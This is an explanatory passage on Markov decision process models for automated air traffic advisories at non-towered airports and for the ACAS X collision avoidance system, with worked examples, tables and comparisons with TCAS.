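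## Time and uncertainty: what the first model left out

Mahboubi and Kochenderfer first tested their policies on traffic that followed the model exactly, then in a three-dimensional simulation where aircraft fly at different speeds and reach their turns at different times. A policy that had done well in the first test did worse in the simulation than having no controller.

### Four aircraft in three dimensions

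Each simulated aircraft has a position $x$ (north, east and down), an airspeed $V$ and a heading $\psi$. Every quarter of a second, the simulation updates them from the bank angle $\phi$ and the climb or descent angle $\gamma$ (here an angle, not the discount factor):

$$\dot{x} = V(\cos\psi,\ \sin\psi,\ -\sin\gamma), \qquad \dot{\psi} = \frac{g\tan\phi}{V}$$

The model limits bank to 45 degrees and climb angle to 5 degrees. At the average speed of 46 meters per second, about 90 knots, these limits allow a quarter turn in seven seconds and a climb of about 790 feet per minute. The model has no wind, and an aircraft immediately reaches the bank angle its pilot wants.

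Each location in the pattern has a waypoint that the simulated pilot steers toward. Once within 50 meters of it, the pilot chooses the next leg using the original model's probabilities. A random error, typically 150 meters horizontally and 20 meters vertically, shifts each waypoint so that circuits vary. The simulation omits this error on final approach so that aircraft touch down on the runway. Aircraft fly at 43 to 49 meters per second.

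The controller still looks up its advisories in the table computed from the MDP, but the aircraft no longer move together, so Mahboubi and Kochenderfer had to decide when it should look. One version checks the table whenever an aircraft reaches a waypoint, and the other checks it every ten seconds. Neither version issues a new advisory until the aircraft that received the last one has acted on it, which can take a while if that aircraft had just started a long leg. This wait may be why the two versions performed almost alike.

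For each policy, Mahboubi and Kochenderfer ran 1,000 cases with α = 0.95. Each case started with four aircraft at random places in the pattern and stopped at the first near mid-air collision (NMAC) or after 20 simulated hours. The baseline was a silent controller.

An NMAC usually means that two aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The paper gives the threshold as 150 meters horizontally "or" 30 meters vertically, which would count two aircraft at the same height on opposite sides of the airport as an NMAC. With altitude errors of 20 meters, any two aircraft at pattern altitude would be within 30 meters vertically about 70 percent of the time, and nearly every run would end within minutes. About a tenth of the runs with advisories lasted the full 20 hours, so the simulation almost certainly used "and".

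### Results of the simulation

With β = 0.5, roughly 900 of the 1,000 runs ended in an NMAC, against roughly 1,000 under silence. The gap looks small because each run stops at its first NMAC, so the count can't exceed 1,000 however dangerous the traffic is. If NMACs arrived at a constant rate, a count of 900 would mean one every 8.7 hours, 990 would mean one every 4.3 hours, and 999 one every 2.9 hours. The count therefore hardly separates a good policy from a poor one, and the time to the first NMAC is more informative. That time was longer than under silence for β = 0.5 and β = 1, and shorter for β = 0.01.

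A controller can delay collisions by keeping aircraft on the ground. Mahboubi and Kochenderfer checked for this by adding up the hours spent in the air, and found more flight hours for β = 0.5 and β = 1 than with a silent controller. The check is useful but incomplete, because possible conflicts depend on the number of pairs of aircraft in the air. Parking two of four aircraft would halve the flying but cut the possible conflicts from six to one, and the paper doesn't report how many aircraft were airborne at once. Still, a high β gives a controller no reason to treat parked aircraft very differently than a silent controller would, so parking is unlikely to explain the whole advantage of these policies.

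The policies issued about one advisory a minute, and more at lower β. If four pilots fly five-minute circuits and make the four calls per circuit that the FAA recommends, they already make about three calls a minute, so the controller would add roughly a third to the radio traffic.

Most NMACs happened on the runway or in the turn from base to final, with or without advisories. Others occurred where arriving aircraft join the pattern, and on the downwind leg where faster aircraft caught slower ones. Mahboubi and Kochenderfer note that real NMACs cluster in similar places, but that the similarity is unsurprising given their assumptions. They also warn against reading the simulated NMACs per hour as real rates, because their simulated pilots never look out of the window and real pilots would avoid many of these encounters.

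### Why the ranking reversed

A low β had meant fewer collisions in the simple test, but the policy with β = 0.01 did worst in the more realistic three-dimensional test. Mahboubi and Kochenderfer attribute this to the taxi area. With β that low, the controller calls parked aircraft out to fly, and it could keep them apart in the simple test but not in the realistic one. In the shorter 2015 paper, Mahboubi attributes the reversal to timing, since the MDP moves all aircraft in step while simulated aircraft spend varying times on each leg.

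The two explanations are compatible. When every aircraft moves to its next location at each step, an aircraft one location behind another stays one location behind while both fly the same route. The policy can therefore space aircraft closely in the pattern without causing collisions in the model. With real timing, the follower may enter the next leg before the leader has left it.

The list of locations also no longer matches the distances between aircraft. An aircraft about to leave one leg is about 90 meters from one that entered the next leg two seconds ago, but the MDP doesn't count this as a collision. It does count a collision when two aircraft are on the same leg, even if they are 15 seconds, or 690 meters, apart. The controller can therefore miss a real conflict and issue an advisory for a harmless one.

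Nobody has reported how much of the reversal comes from each cause. Running the simulation with the taxi penalty set to zero would help separate them, and Mahboubi and Kochenderfer call for a study of how the taxi cost compares with the other costs.

### Letting aircraft move one at a time

A *continuous-time MDP* has no steps. Each aircraft stays in its location for a random time and then moves, whatever the others are doing. In place of transition probabilities per step, the model has an *intensity matrix* $Q$ for each action. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which an aircraft in location $i$ moves to location $j$. Mahboubi writes it as

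$$Q = M(T - I)$$

where $T$ holds the transition probabilities of the original model, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $M$ is a diagonal matrix of departure rates. The departure rate of a location is one divided by the average time spent there.

An aircraft on U2, the later part of the climb, can turn left or right. If it stays there 40 seconds on average, its departure rate is 1/40 = 0.025 per second. With no advisory, the rate is 0.0125 for each turn. If the controller advises a left turn and α is 0.95, the rates become 0.02375 for left and 0.00125 for right. The total is still 0.025, so the advisory changes the likely direction of the turn but not the average time on U2.

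The matrix for several aircraft follows from the individual ones. For two aircraft it is

$$Q_{12} = Q_1 \otimes I + I \otimes Q_2$$

where $\otimes$, the Kronecker product, pairs every location of one aircraft with every location of the other. Each term moves one aircraft and holds the other still, since two aircraft never move at exactly the same instant. This makes the model sparser than the original. If each of four aircraft has two possible next locations, a joint state has eight possible successors instead of sixteen.

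*Uniformization* turns the continuous-time model back into an ordinary MDP by using a clock that ticks at random, on average at least as fast as any joint state can change. Four aircraft with 40-second legs produce a move every 10 seconds on average, so the clock ticks at that rate and each tick moves exactly one aircraft. Where aircraft move less often, some ticks change nothing. Value iteration then works as before, but each tick covers on average a quarter of the time of an old step. To discount the future equally, γ has to rise from 0.95 to about 0.987, which increases the number of sweeps from 135 to around 530. The model now includes the case in which a follower moves up before the leader has left.

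The number of joint states is still 531,441. To avoid listing them, Mahboubi proposed a *continuous-time Bayesian network*, which stores a small matrix for each aircraft and records which aircraft influence which. The network could also model pilots reacting to each other, for instance by making a base turn less likely while another aircraft is on final. Mahboubi planned to solve the model with an existing linear-programming method that finds an approximate answer in linear time if the reward splits into parts. The collision cost can almost be split into a sum over pairs of aircraft, but that sum would count three aircraft in one location as three collisions instead of two.

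The paper from this work is Mahboubi and Kochenderfer's *Continuous time autonomous air traffic control for non-towered airports*, presented at the 2015 IEEE Conference on Decision and Control. Its conference record has no abstract, and Mahboubi's outline of the plan includes no results for the continuous-time controller.

### Why leg times are not exponential

In a continuous-time MDP, the time in a location must follow an exponential distribution. If the average is 40 seconds, the chance that an aircraft has left after $t$ seconds is $1 - e^{-t/40}$, so 22 percent of aircraft leave within 10 seconds and 14 percent are still there after 80. At 46 meters per second (about 89 knots), a 40-second leg is 1,840 meters long, and an aircraft would need to fly at about 360 knots to finish it in 10 seconds.

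The exponential distribution also has no memory. In the model, an aircraft that has flown a leg for 35 seconds has, on average, another 40 to go, the same as one that has just arrived. If a second aircraft now enters the leg, it has a 50 percent chance of leaving first. In the three-dimensional simulation, the fastest aircraft gains only 6 meters per second on the slowest and would need more than four minutes to make up a 35-second lead. The exponential model allows overtaking, which the original model did not, but makes it far too likely.

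A *semi-Markov decision process* allows any distribution of times. It replaces the transition probability with a joint probability $P(s', \tau \mid s, a)$ of the next state $s'$ and the time $\tau$ spent before reaching it. With a discount rate $r$ per second, the Bellman equation becomes

$$V(s) = \min_a \Big[\, C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \int_0^\infty e^{-r\tau}\, P(s', \tau \mid s,a)\, V(s')\, d\tau \Big]$$

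where $C(s,a)$ is now the expected cost over the whole stay. The method suits a process with one clock. *The Application of Semi-Markov Decision Processes to Queueing of Aircraft for Landing* uses it to decide which classes of commercial jet may join an airport's landing queue, with service times based on data from Pittsburgh.

Each aircraft in the traffic pattern needs its own clock to track how long it has been on its current leg. When aircraft B turns, aircraft A may already be 30 seconds into its leg, and the controller needs to know this to predict when A will turn. The state in an ordinary semi-Markov model contains only the aircraft's locations, and timing restarts whenever one of them changes. Models that keep several clocks running are called *generalized* semi-Markov processes, and they are much harder to solve.

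### Dividing a leg into phases

One way around this is to build a realistic leg time from several exponential ones. Such *phase-type* distributions can approximate any distribution of durations as closely as desired (Nodelman, Shelton and Koller, 2012, *Expectation Maximization and Complex Duration Distributions for Continuous Time Bayesian Networks*). If a leg consists of four phases in a row, each lasting 10 seconds on average, the total still averages 40 seconds, but only 2 percent of aircraft leave within the first 10. In the overtaking example, suppose the leader is in its last phase and the follower in its first. To overtake, the follower must finish four phases before the leader finishes one, which has a probability of (1/2)⁴, or about 6 percent.

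Younes and Simmons (2004), in *Solving generalized semi-Markov decision processes using continuous phase-type distributions*, combine phases with uniformization to turn a model with many clocks into an ordinary MDP. They report better policies than those from standard semi-Markov methods.

However, with four phases in every location, each aircraft has 108 possible states instead of 27. This multiplies the joint states of four aircraft by 4⁴ = 256, to 136 million. Merging equivalent arrangements would reduce the total to about 6 million, which is manageable.

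Four phases are still a crude fit because they give a standard deviation of 20 seconds around the 40-second average. In the three-dimensional simulation, the waypoint errors and the range of speeds together suggest a standard deviation of about 5 seconds, which would take 64 phases to match.

| Phases per location | Standard deviation of a 40-second leg | Aircraft leaving within 10 seconds | Joint states of four aircraft | Joint states after merging |
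|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 s | 22% | 531,441 | 27,405 |
| 4 | 20 s | 2% | 136 million | 6 million |
| 16 | 10 s | Under 0.001% | 35 billion | 1.5 billion |
| 64 | 5 s | Practically none | 8.9 trillion | 370 billion |

*Observation-Enhanced QoS Analysis of Component-Based Systems* (2018), a study of software performance, also warns that modeling nearly fixed delays takes extremely large numbers of states. The time an aircraft takes to fly a leg of known length at a nearly constant speed is such a delay.

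Phases also do not physically exist, as Younes notes in *Planning and execution with phase transitions*, so a controller has to infer which one an aircraft is in. If an aircraft has been on a four-phase leg for 30 seconds, the chances that it is in phases one to four are about 8, 23, 35 and 35 percent. In a traffic pattern, the sensor shows how far along the leg the aircraft has flown. A model could use that distance directly instead of inferring the phase, but this would require a larger state.

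### Acting on uncertain positions

A real controller would have sensors with errors, gaps and delays. The partially observable MDP (POMDP) that Mahboubi proposed for this case adds a list of possible observations $o$ and a probability $O(o \mid s)$ of each observation in each state. The controller cannot look up the state, so it keeps a *belief* $b(s)$, the probability of every state given all observations and advisories so far. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

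$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s') \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

The sum predicts where the aircraft will be, and the factor in front corrects the prediction with the new observation.

Suppose an aircraft was on downwind with probability 0.8 and on base with probability 0.2. Since then, an aircraft on downwind would have turned to base with probability 0.5, and one on base would still be there. The predicted probabilities are now 0.4 for downwind and 0.6 for base.

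A new position fix puts the aircraft 200 meters inside the downwind track, toward the runway. An aircraft on downwind should be on the track, one on base should be about 600 meters inside it, and the fix has a standard error of 200 meters. The fix is one standard error from the downwind position and two from the base position, which gives relative likelihoods of 0.61 and 0.14.

| Leg | Predicted | Likelihood of the fix | Product | New belief |
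|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downwind | 0.4 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| Base | 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

The controller had thought a base turn more likely than not, but now puts the probability at 25%. An advisory to extend the downwind leg has lost much less of its value than the prediction suggested, but there is still a 25% chance that it would reach the pilot after the turn.

Tracking the belief takes little computation if the pilots act independently and the sensor can tell the aircraft apart, since four lists of 27 probabilities are enough. Choosing the best action is harder, because the policy needs an action for every possible belief, and there are infinitely many. A common shortcut, QMDP, takes the costs already computed for each known state, averages them over the belief and picks the action with the lowest average. It implicitly assumes that all uncertainty will vanish after the next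 step, so a QMDP controller would assign no value to asking a pilot for a position report.

### Particle filters and online planning

Once the state includes speed, time on the leg and the pilot's habits, listing probabilities becomes impractical. A *particle filter* represents the belief by a large number of complete guesses, called particles. For each new observation, the filter

1. moves every particle forward by simulating what the aircraft might have done,
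2. gives each particle a weight equal to the likelihood of the observation if that guess were true, and
3. draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights.

In the example above, 1,000 particles would split into about 400 on downwind and 600 on base after the prediction, then about 750 and 250 after the fix.

A particle can carry extra information with almost no added computation. Recording that a pilot has ignored an advisory would multiply the original model's states by 16, but it adds only one entry to a particle. Suppose a tenth of pilots have no working radio and go the advised way half the time by chance, while the rest follow advice 95 percent of the time. After one ignored advisory, the chance that the pilot has no radio rises from 10 to about 53 percent, so the controller should start directing the other aircraft instead.

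The filter handles rare behavior poorly. If one aircraft in 5,000 does something unusual, 1,000 particles will contain no example of it about 80 percent of the time, and the filter can only assign weight to guesses already among its particles. A working system would need to add unusual guesses on purpose.

*Online planning* replaces the precomputed table with a calculation at each decision. The controller draws particles from its belief, simulates the traffic for a few minutes after each possible advisory, and issues the advisory with the lowest average cost. The simulation can use realistic leg times and speeds, because the method needs only a program that generates outcomes. With nine possible actions and 1,000 five-minute runs for each, a simulation like the three-dimensional one would make about 43 million aircraft updates per decision, which might take one processor core a second or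 two.

The precision of the estimate depends on how rare collisions are. If 2 percent of runs end in a collision, the estimate from 1,000 runs has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, or 4 points of cost, which is precise enough to judge an advisory that costs 10 points (β = 0.01). If the true chance is one in 10,000, about nine in ten batches of 1,000 runs will contain no collision, and plain simulation can't tell a safe advisory from a slightly dangerous one. An online planner also produces no table that a reviewer can inspect before the system goes into use.

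Bai, Hsu and colleagues applied a related sampling method to collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft because POMDP algorithms that list discrete states could not handle the problem's many continuous quantities.

### Learning an airport from radar

The 2015 model assumes equal chances at every branch, and its simulation uses speeds and turns that Mahboubi and Kochenderfer chose by engineering judgment. For the 2016 doctoral thesis, Mahboubi learned the pattern from radar recordings with a *hidden Markov model*, which is a POMDP without actions or costs. In this model, an aircraft moves between hidden locations, and each location produces noisy observations. Perrichon, Gendre and Klein used a hidden Markov model in *Hidden Markov Models and Flight Phase Identification* to divide recorded flights into six phases, such as taxi, climb and cruise, with a median accuracy of about 97 percent. The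 legs of a traffic pattern are probably harder to identify because neighboring legs differ less in speed and altitude than those phases do.

The usual fitting method, expectation maximization, starts with guessed parameters. It computes how likely each aircraft was to be in each location at each moment, re-estimates the parameters from those probabilities, and repeats. In the continuous-time version that Nodelman and colleagues describe, the new parameters are ratios of expected counts and times. If the recorded aircraft spent an expected 40,000 seconds on U2 and left it an expected 1,000 times, the estimated departure rate is 0.025 per second. If an expected 930 of those departures were left turns, the estimated chance of a left turn is 93 percent, replacing the assumed 50 percent.

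Mahboubi then modeled the choice of advisories as a partially observable semi-Markov decision process, which combines uncertain positions with realistic leg times. The thesis abstract lists exponential times, phase-type distributions, online algorithms and particle filters as the approximations. It gives no figures for the simulations of a nominal airport and a learned one, so it is unclear from the abstract which approximation worked best or how much any of them improved on the 2015 policy. In *Automated Air Traffic Control*, a short summary on a personal website, Mahboubi describes the solution methods as reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error, often in simulation.

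In a related study, Mahboubi and Kochenderfer found that an existing method for grouping the points where aircraft turn performed poorly on real, noisy radar tracks, according to *Learning Probabilistic Trajectory Models of Aircraft in Terminal Airspace from Position Data* (Barratt, Kochenderfer and Boyd, 2018). Mahboubi and Kochenderfer replaced it with a hidden semi-Markov model of the movement between turning points at small airports.

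Barratt and colleagues instead used six months of FAA data to group whole tracks by shape, then built a model that generates new tracks around the typical ones. Two professional pilots were shown pairs of real and generated tracks and picked out the generated one 54 percent of the time, little better than guessing. The test airport was New York's John F. Kennedy, which has a control tower and where 91 percent of operations are commercial, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a small field where pilots choose their own spacing.

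They suggest using the generator to look for failures in Mahboubi and Kochenderfer's controller, for example by adding more traffic or more erratic tracks. But the generator draws each track in advance and independently of the other aircraft, so a track does not change when the controller advises its pilot to extend the downwind leg. Such a test could show whether the controller issues a sensible advisory in time, but could not measure how many conflicts the advice would resolve.

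## Collision avoidance between two aircraft

The most developed use of MDPs in aviation deals with two aircraft that may collide within the next minute. Before moving to Stanford, Kochenderfer worked on this problem at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, where the FAA funded the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) as a successor to TCAS. ACAS X uses the same method as the traffic-pattern model, but its states don't include a runway or pattern legs, and its advisories to airliner crews only concern climbing and descending.

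### How TCAS picks a maneuver

TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude, and the delay in the reply gives the distance. TCAS then extends both flight paths in straight lines. If the time to closest approach and the predicted miss distance are both small, the crew hears "Traffic, Traffic" and, if the threat grows, a resolution advisory such as "Climb, Climb".

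Katz and colleagues describe how TCAS selects an advisory. It projects a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming the pilot does nothing for five seconds and then accelerates steadily, and chooses the direction that gives more vertical separation at the closest point. It then compares weaker and stronger advisories in that direction and picks the weakest that provides the required separation.

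Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude, 25 seconds from their closest approach, and the required separation is 400 feet. If one pilot responds with a 0.25 g acceleration into a climb at 1,500 feet per minute, the aircraft gains about 460 feet in the 20 seconds after the pilot reacts, which is enough. If the alert comes with only 20 seconds left, the same climb gains about 335 feet, so the logic would have to command a climb at 2,500 feet per minute.

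In simulations, TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carries it, and about 62 if both do and both crews respond. However, its straight-line projection considers only one possible future. The designers added many rules to handle noisy sensors, late pilot responses and changes of plan, and the effects of changing any of these rules are hard to predict. The rules also produce many unnecessary advisories. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that most advisories in more than four years of American monitoring came during normal, safe operations. Of all advisories, 51 percent went to aircraft passing 500 feet apart vertically under visual separation, and 15 percent arose in airport traffic patterns.

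### The encounter as a state

ACAS X replaces the rules with a table of costs. The state describes its own aircraft and the other aircraft, called the "intruder", relative to each other. *Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments* (Asmar, 2013) gives the grid for an early version.

| Variable | Range | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude of the intruder relative to own aircraft | ±4,000 feet | 31 |
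| Own vertical rate | ±10,000 feet per minute | 25 |
| Intruder's vertical rate | ±10,000 feet per minute | 25 |
| Time until the aircraft are close horizontally | 0 to 40 seconds | 41 |
| Current advisory, and whether the pilot is following it | | 19 |

Multiplying the last column gives about 15 million states. The state includes the current advisory because changing it, for example from "climb" to "descend", makes the pilot lose time and confidence.

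The actions are ranges of vertical rate. A crew can receive nine messages, counting silence: do not climb, do not descend, maintain the present climb, maintain the present descent, and climb or descend at no less than either 1,500 or 2,500 feet per minute. The model has eleven actions because it treats a 1,500-foot-per-minute climb or descend advisory that follows an earlier advisory as a separate action with a brisker response.

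Asmar assigns a cost of 0.65 to an NMAC, between 0.0005 and 0.0023 to most new advisories, 0.005 to strengthening an advisory and 0.008 to reversing one. An advisory with a cost of 0.0023 is worth issuing if it lowers the chance of an NMAC by more than about 0.35 percentage points. This corresponds to a β below 0.004 in the traffic-pattern model, whereas the policies that did well in Mahboubi and Kochenderfer's three-dimensional simulation used 0.5 or 1. The values differ so much mainly because a collision in the pattern model means two aircraft sharing a leg, which is far less serious than an NMAC.

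### Working backward from the collision

The computation starts at the moment the aircraft would meet and works backward one second at a time. A reduced version with invented numbers shows the steps.

A Markov decision process can model the encounter by dividing relative altitude into blocks. The penalty is 1,000 if both aircraft are in the same block when time runs out, and 50 for each step with an advisory. Without an advisory, the equipped aircraft stays in its block with probability 0.5 and drifts one block up or down with probability 0.25 each. After a "climb" advisory, it moves up one block with probability 0.8, two blocks with probability 0.1, and not at all with probability 0.1. A "descend" advisory has the same probabilities for downward movement.

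| Steps left | Blocks above the intruder | Expected cost of silence | Expected cost of "climb" | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 500 | 150 | Advisory |
| 1 | 1 | 250 | 50 | Climb |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 50 | Silence |
| 2 | 0 | 100 | 105 | Silence |
| 2 | 1 | 62.5 | 55 | Climb |
| 2 | 2 | 12.5 | 50 | Silence |

The rows for two steps use only the best costs from the rows for one step. If the aircraft are level with each other and the system stays silent, half the time they are still level at the next step, at a cost of 150, and half the time they are one block apart, at a cost of 50, for an average of 100. An immediate climb costs 50 and most likely leaves the aircraft one block above the intruder, where it needs another advisory.

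With two steps left, the best policy therefore alerts an aircraft one block above the intruder but not one at the same height. Kochenderfer and colleagues found the same gap in alerts, visible as a notch in plots of a simplified collision-avoidance policy. When the aircraft are at nearly the same height, it is better to wait and see which one ends up higher, since an early choice of direction may need reversing. TCAS has no such delay, and the notch surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

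Their plots also show no advisory in the last five seconds, because that simplified model assumes every pilot responds after exactly five seconds. The model behind ACAS X allows for both quick and slow responses, so a late advisory can still be worth issuing.

### The lookup, once a second

In flight, the system uses a shortcut called QMDP instead of planning. Once a second, it updates its belief about the state from the sensors, averages the stored cost of each advisory over that belief, and issues the advisory with the lowest average.

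Averaging costs over the aircraft's possible positions can change which action is best. In the example with two steps left, suppose the altitude readings make it equally likely that the aircraft is one block above the intruder or one block below. If the system knew which, an advisory would be best in either case. But "climb" costs 55 if the aircraft is above and 180 if it is below, an average of 117.5, and "descend" has the same average. Issuing no advisory costs 62.5 either way, so the system waits for a better reading.

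During the lookup, ACAS X also adds penalties that depend on factors outside the state. For example, it penalizes changing an advisory within ten seconds of issuing it, and it gives advisories close to the ground an infinite penalty. It uses the same method to coordinate two equipped aircraft. The aircraft with the lower transponder address leads and sends the other a message such as "do not climb", and the follower's system then gives every climbing advisory an infinite penalty.

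Asmar simulated 1.3 million encounters in which both aircraft carried ACAS X. Without coordination, the two systems sometimes send both aircraft the same way. The *risk ratio*, which is the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it, was 0.053 without coordination and 0.0019 with the best form of coordination, about 28 times lower.

### Splitting seven variables into two problems

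The model treats the time until the aircraft are close horizontally as known, but that time depends on where both pilots steer. A full description of an encounter replaces it with three variables: the horizontal distance between the aircraft, their relative horizontal speed, and the angle between their relative horizontal motion and the line joining them. With the relative altitude, the two vertical rates and the advisory, the state then has seven variables.

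Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011), in *Partially-Controlled Markov Decision Processes for Collision Avoidance Systems*, divided the vertical variables into 213,000 states and the horizontal ones into 730,000. Combining them would give about 155 billion states and a table of more than a terabyte. They avoided this by assuming that a vertical advisory has no effect on horizontal motion. This splits the problem into a vertical part that the system controls and a horizontal part that it can only observe.

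For the controlled part, they computed $J_k(s_v, a)$, the expected cost of advisory $a$ in vertical state $s_v$ if the aircraft will come within 500 feet horizontally in exactly $k$ seconds. For the uncontrolled part, they computed $D_k(s_h)$, the probability that this happens in $k$ seconds from horizontal state $s_h$. In flight, the system combines the two:

$$J(s,a) = \sum_{k=0}^{39} D_k(s_h)\, J_k(s_v,a) \;+\; D_{>39}(s_h)\, J_{>39}(s_v,a)$$

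The last term accounts for the possibility that the aircraft do not come close within the 39 seconds. Each of the two calculations took less than two minutes, and the tables fit in 500 megabytes.

In the block example, when an aircraft is one block above the intruder with one step left, staying silent has an expected cost of 250 if the paths converge and 0 if they don't. "Climb" has a cost of 50 in both cases, so it is worthwhile if the chance of convergence exceeds 20 percent. With two steps left, the chance must exceed 87 percent, because the system can still wait.

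### Pilots who respond late

The traffic-pattern model does not record whether the pilot ignored an earlier call. *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* (Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, 2011) includes the pilot's response in the state. In its model, a pilot who has not yet responded to a first advisory does so with probability 1/6 each second. The average delay is five seconds, as in TCAS, but about 13 percent of pilots have still not responded after ten seconds.

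The system cannot directly observe whether the pilot is responding, so it estimates the probability from the aircraft's vertical rate and updates it every second using Bayes' rule.

The researchers compared three systems: logic built for random pilot delays, logic built for fixed delays, and TCAS. They ran each on half a million encounters generated by a statistical model of American radar tracks, once with pilots who respond after random delays and once with pilots who always take five seconds to respond to a first advisory and three seconds to respond to later ones.

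| Logic | NMACs per 100,000 encounters, random delays | NMACs per 100,000 encounters, fixed delays | Encounters with an advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDP built for random delays | 7.2 | 5.9 | 13% |
| MDP built for fixed delays | 14.0 | 5.8 | 12% |
| TCAS | 26.9 | 11.3 | 48% |

Designing for random pilot delays barely hurts performance when pilots respond on time, and it halves the number of NMACs when they don't. This is a stronger reason to model people's behavior as random than the pattern model provides, since an error in α mattered little there as long as α stayed on the correct side of 0.5. However, all the simulated pilots eventually follow a first advisory that stays in force, whereas in EUROCONTROL's data a majority of crews ignored the advisory or flew against it.

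### The margin over TCAS shrank with realism

The MDP logic's advantage over TCAS shrank as the tests became more realistic. In Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos's million encounters, the MDP logic allowed 2 NMACs and TCAS allowed 101. But the researchers had optimized the MDP logic for the random accelerations that both aircraft followed in those encounters, and TCAS reversed its advisory in 19 percent of them. On encounters modeled on radar data, the advantage fell from a factor of 50 to between 2 and 4 (see the table above).

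By 2012 the design team had tuned the logic over several rounds to satisfy pilots and regulators as well as to prevent collisions. Kochenderfer and colleagues then reported a risk ratio of 0.048 for ACAS X and 0.090 for TCAS, a reduction of 46 percent, with 40 percent fewer advisories. The later *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* puts the safety benefit of the airliner version at 16 to 24 percent when pilots follow their advisories. These studies use different encounters and versions of the logic, so their results don't form a clean trend. Still, the sequence resembles the results for the traffic-pattern policy, which performed best when traffic behaved exactly as the MDP assumed.

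### Turn advisories and larger tables

The table that Kochenderfer and colleagues described in 2012 had up to 10 million states and took up about 300 megabytes. The tables have since grown, mostly because newer versions also advise turns.

ACAS Xu is the version for large unmanned aircraft, which often cannot climb as fast as an airliner. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, describe its horizontal logic. The state has seven variables:

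- time until the aircraft are close vertically,
- distance to the intruder,
- bearing of the intruder from the aircraft's nose,
- heading of the intruder relative to the aircraft's own,
- own speed,
- the intruder's speed, and
- the previous advisory.

Here the system controls the horizontal motion and reduces the vertical motion to a single time value, reversing the roles in the split. Its five advisories are clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Each previous advisory has its own table, with nearly 90 million states and a size of 944 megabytes, for a total of 4.7 gigabytes.

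The collision avoidance tables take up a lot of memory for a small aircraft's computer, so researchers have tried to compress them. One approach trains neural networks to imitate the tables. The best-known set has 45 networks and takes up a few megabytes. Boniol and colleagues tested five of these networks and found that they matched the table in 92 to 99 percent of states that call for no advisory, but in only 57 to 70 percent of states that call for a turn, where accuracy matters most.

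Their own method reproduces every decision exactly. It writes each state as 30 binary digits and builds a diagram that checks the digits one at a time and merges branches that lead to the same result. Neighboring states usually have the same advisory, so many branches merge, and each table shrinks to between 1.8 and 2.8 megabytes.

The diagrams keep only the best advisory and discard the costs, so they work only for encounters with a single intruder. When several aircraft are near, ACAS X looks up the costs for each intruder separately, finds each advisory's highest cost across the intruders, and chooses the advisory for which that cost is lowest. In a traffic pattern with four aircraft, each pilot has three potential intruders, so the diagrams would not be enough.

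### Logic for small aircraft

Katz and colleagues put the rate of mid-air collisions in American general aviation at about one in 4 million flight hours, 160 times the rate for jet transports worldwide. The figure covers all American general aviation, not just flights around airports without towers, but they name dense traffic near airports as one of the causes.

TCAS does not suit general aviation aircraft. It needs expensive hardware and more electrical power than many of them can supply, and it advises climbs they cannot fly. Mahboubi and Kochenderfer's simulated aircraft could climb at only about 790 feet per minute. The next table is for aircraft that start in level flight, and it uses TCAS's assumption that the pilot waits five seconds and then accelerates vertically at 0.25 g.

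| Advised rate (feet per minute) | Height gained after 25 seconds | Time needed to gain 100 feet |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 160 feet | 17.5 seconds |
| 1,000 | 315 feet | 12 seconds |
| 1,500 | 460 feet | 10.6 seconds |

An aircraft that climbs or descends at 500 feet per minute needs about seven seconds more warning than one that does so at 1,500 feet per minute to clear the vertical limit of a near mid-air collision (NMAC). Earlier warnings rest on less certain predictions, so they are more often unnecessary.

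*Collision avoidance for general aviation* (Billingsley, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) uses an MDP to optimize collision-avoidance logic for general aviation aircraft. The logic issues only climb, descend and level-off advisories, and the paper compares versions with rates of 500 and 1,000 feet per minute. In simulated encounters, it also compares the logic with TCAS and with a simple rule that goes the opposite way from whichever the other aircraft chooses. The intruder is either an aircraft with TCAS or another light aircraft with a collision-avoidance system.

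When both aircraft were light, the optimized logic was 3.1 times safer than TCAS at a climb rate of 500 feet per minute and 3.6 times safer at 1,000. If the TCAS baseline was the same in both comparisons, doubling the climb rate removed only about 14 percent of the remaining risk, and most of the improvement came from better decisions about when to alert and which way to go. Alerts and reversals were also less likely than with TCAS. The best version heavily penalized reversals, and in one case the light aircraft never received one. An intruder with TCAS reversed slightly more often but had to strengthen its advisories less.

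These results are encouraging for encounters between two light aircraft, but they come from general encounters. The comparison with TCAS is also lenient, because TCAS was never designed for aircraft that climb so slowly.

### What became of the versions

ACAS Xp was meant to bring this logic to general aviation. It would have relied on ADS-B, which broadcasts an aircraft's satellite-derived position, and so avoided the cost of querying transponders. The European Union's research portal, CORDIS, describes work on a general-aviation variant as early research, and the ATM Master Plan's *Airborne Collision Avoidance for General Aviation and Rotorcraft* lists ACAS Xp with no date for entering service. A 2025 review by Katz and colleagues credits the FAA's program manager, Neal Suchy, with funding "all four" variants of ACAS X. It names Xa, Xu, sXu and Xr but doesn't mention Xp. It seems that the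 plan lapsed and light aircraft still have no widely used collision-avoidance system.

The airliner version, Xa, is the furthest along. It has standards in both the United States and Europe, and EUROCAE (2023), the European standards body, has published a revised standard covering Xa and Xo, a mode for special operations. FlightGlobal reports that American and European regulators have acted to permit ACAS X in commercial airspace. Xu has had a standard since 2020. sXu is for small drones, and Xr, for helicopters and air taxis, is still in development.

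### In the traffic pattern

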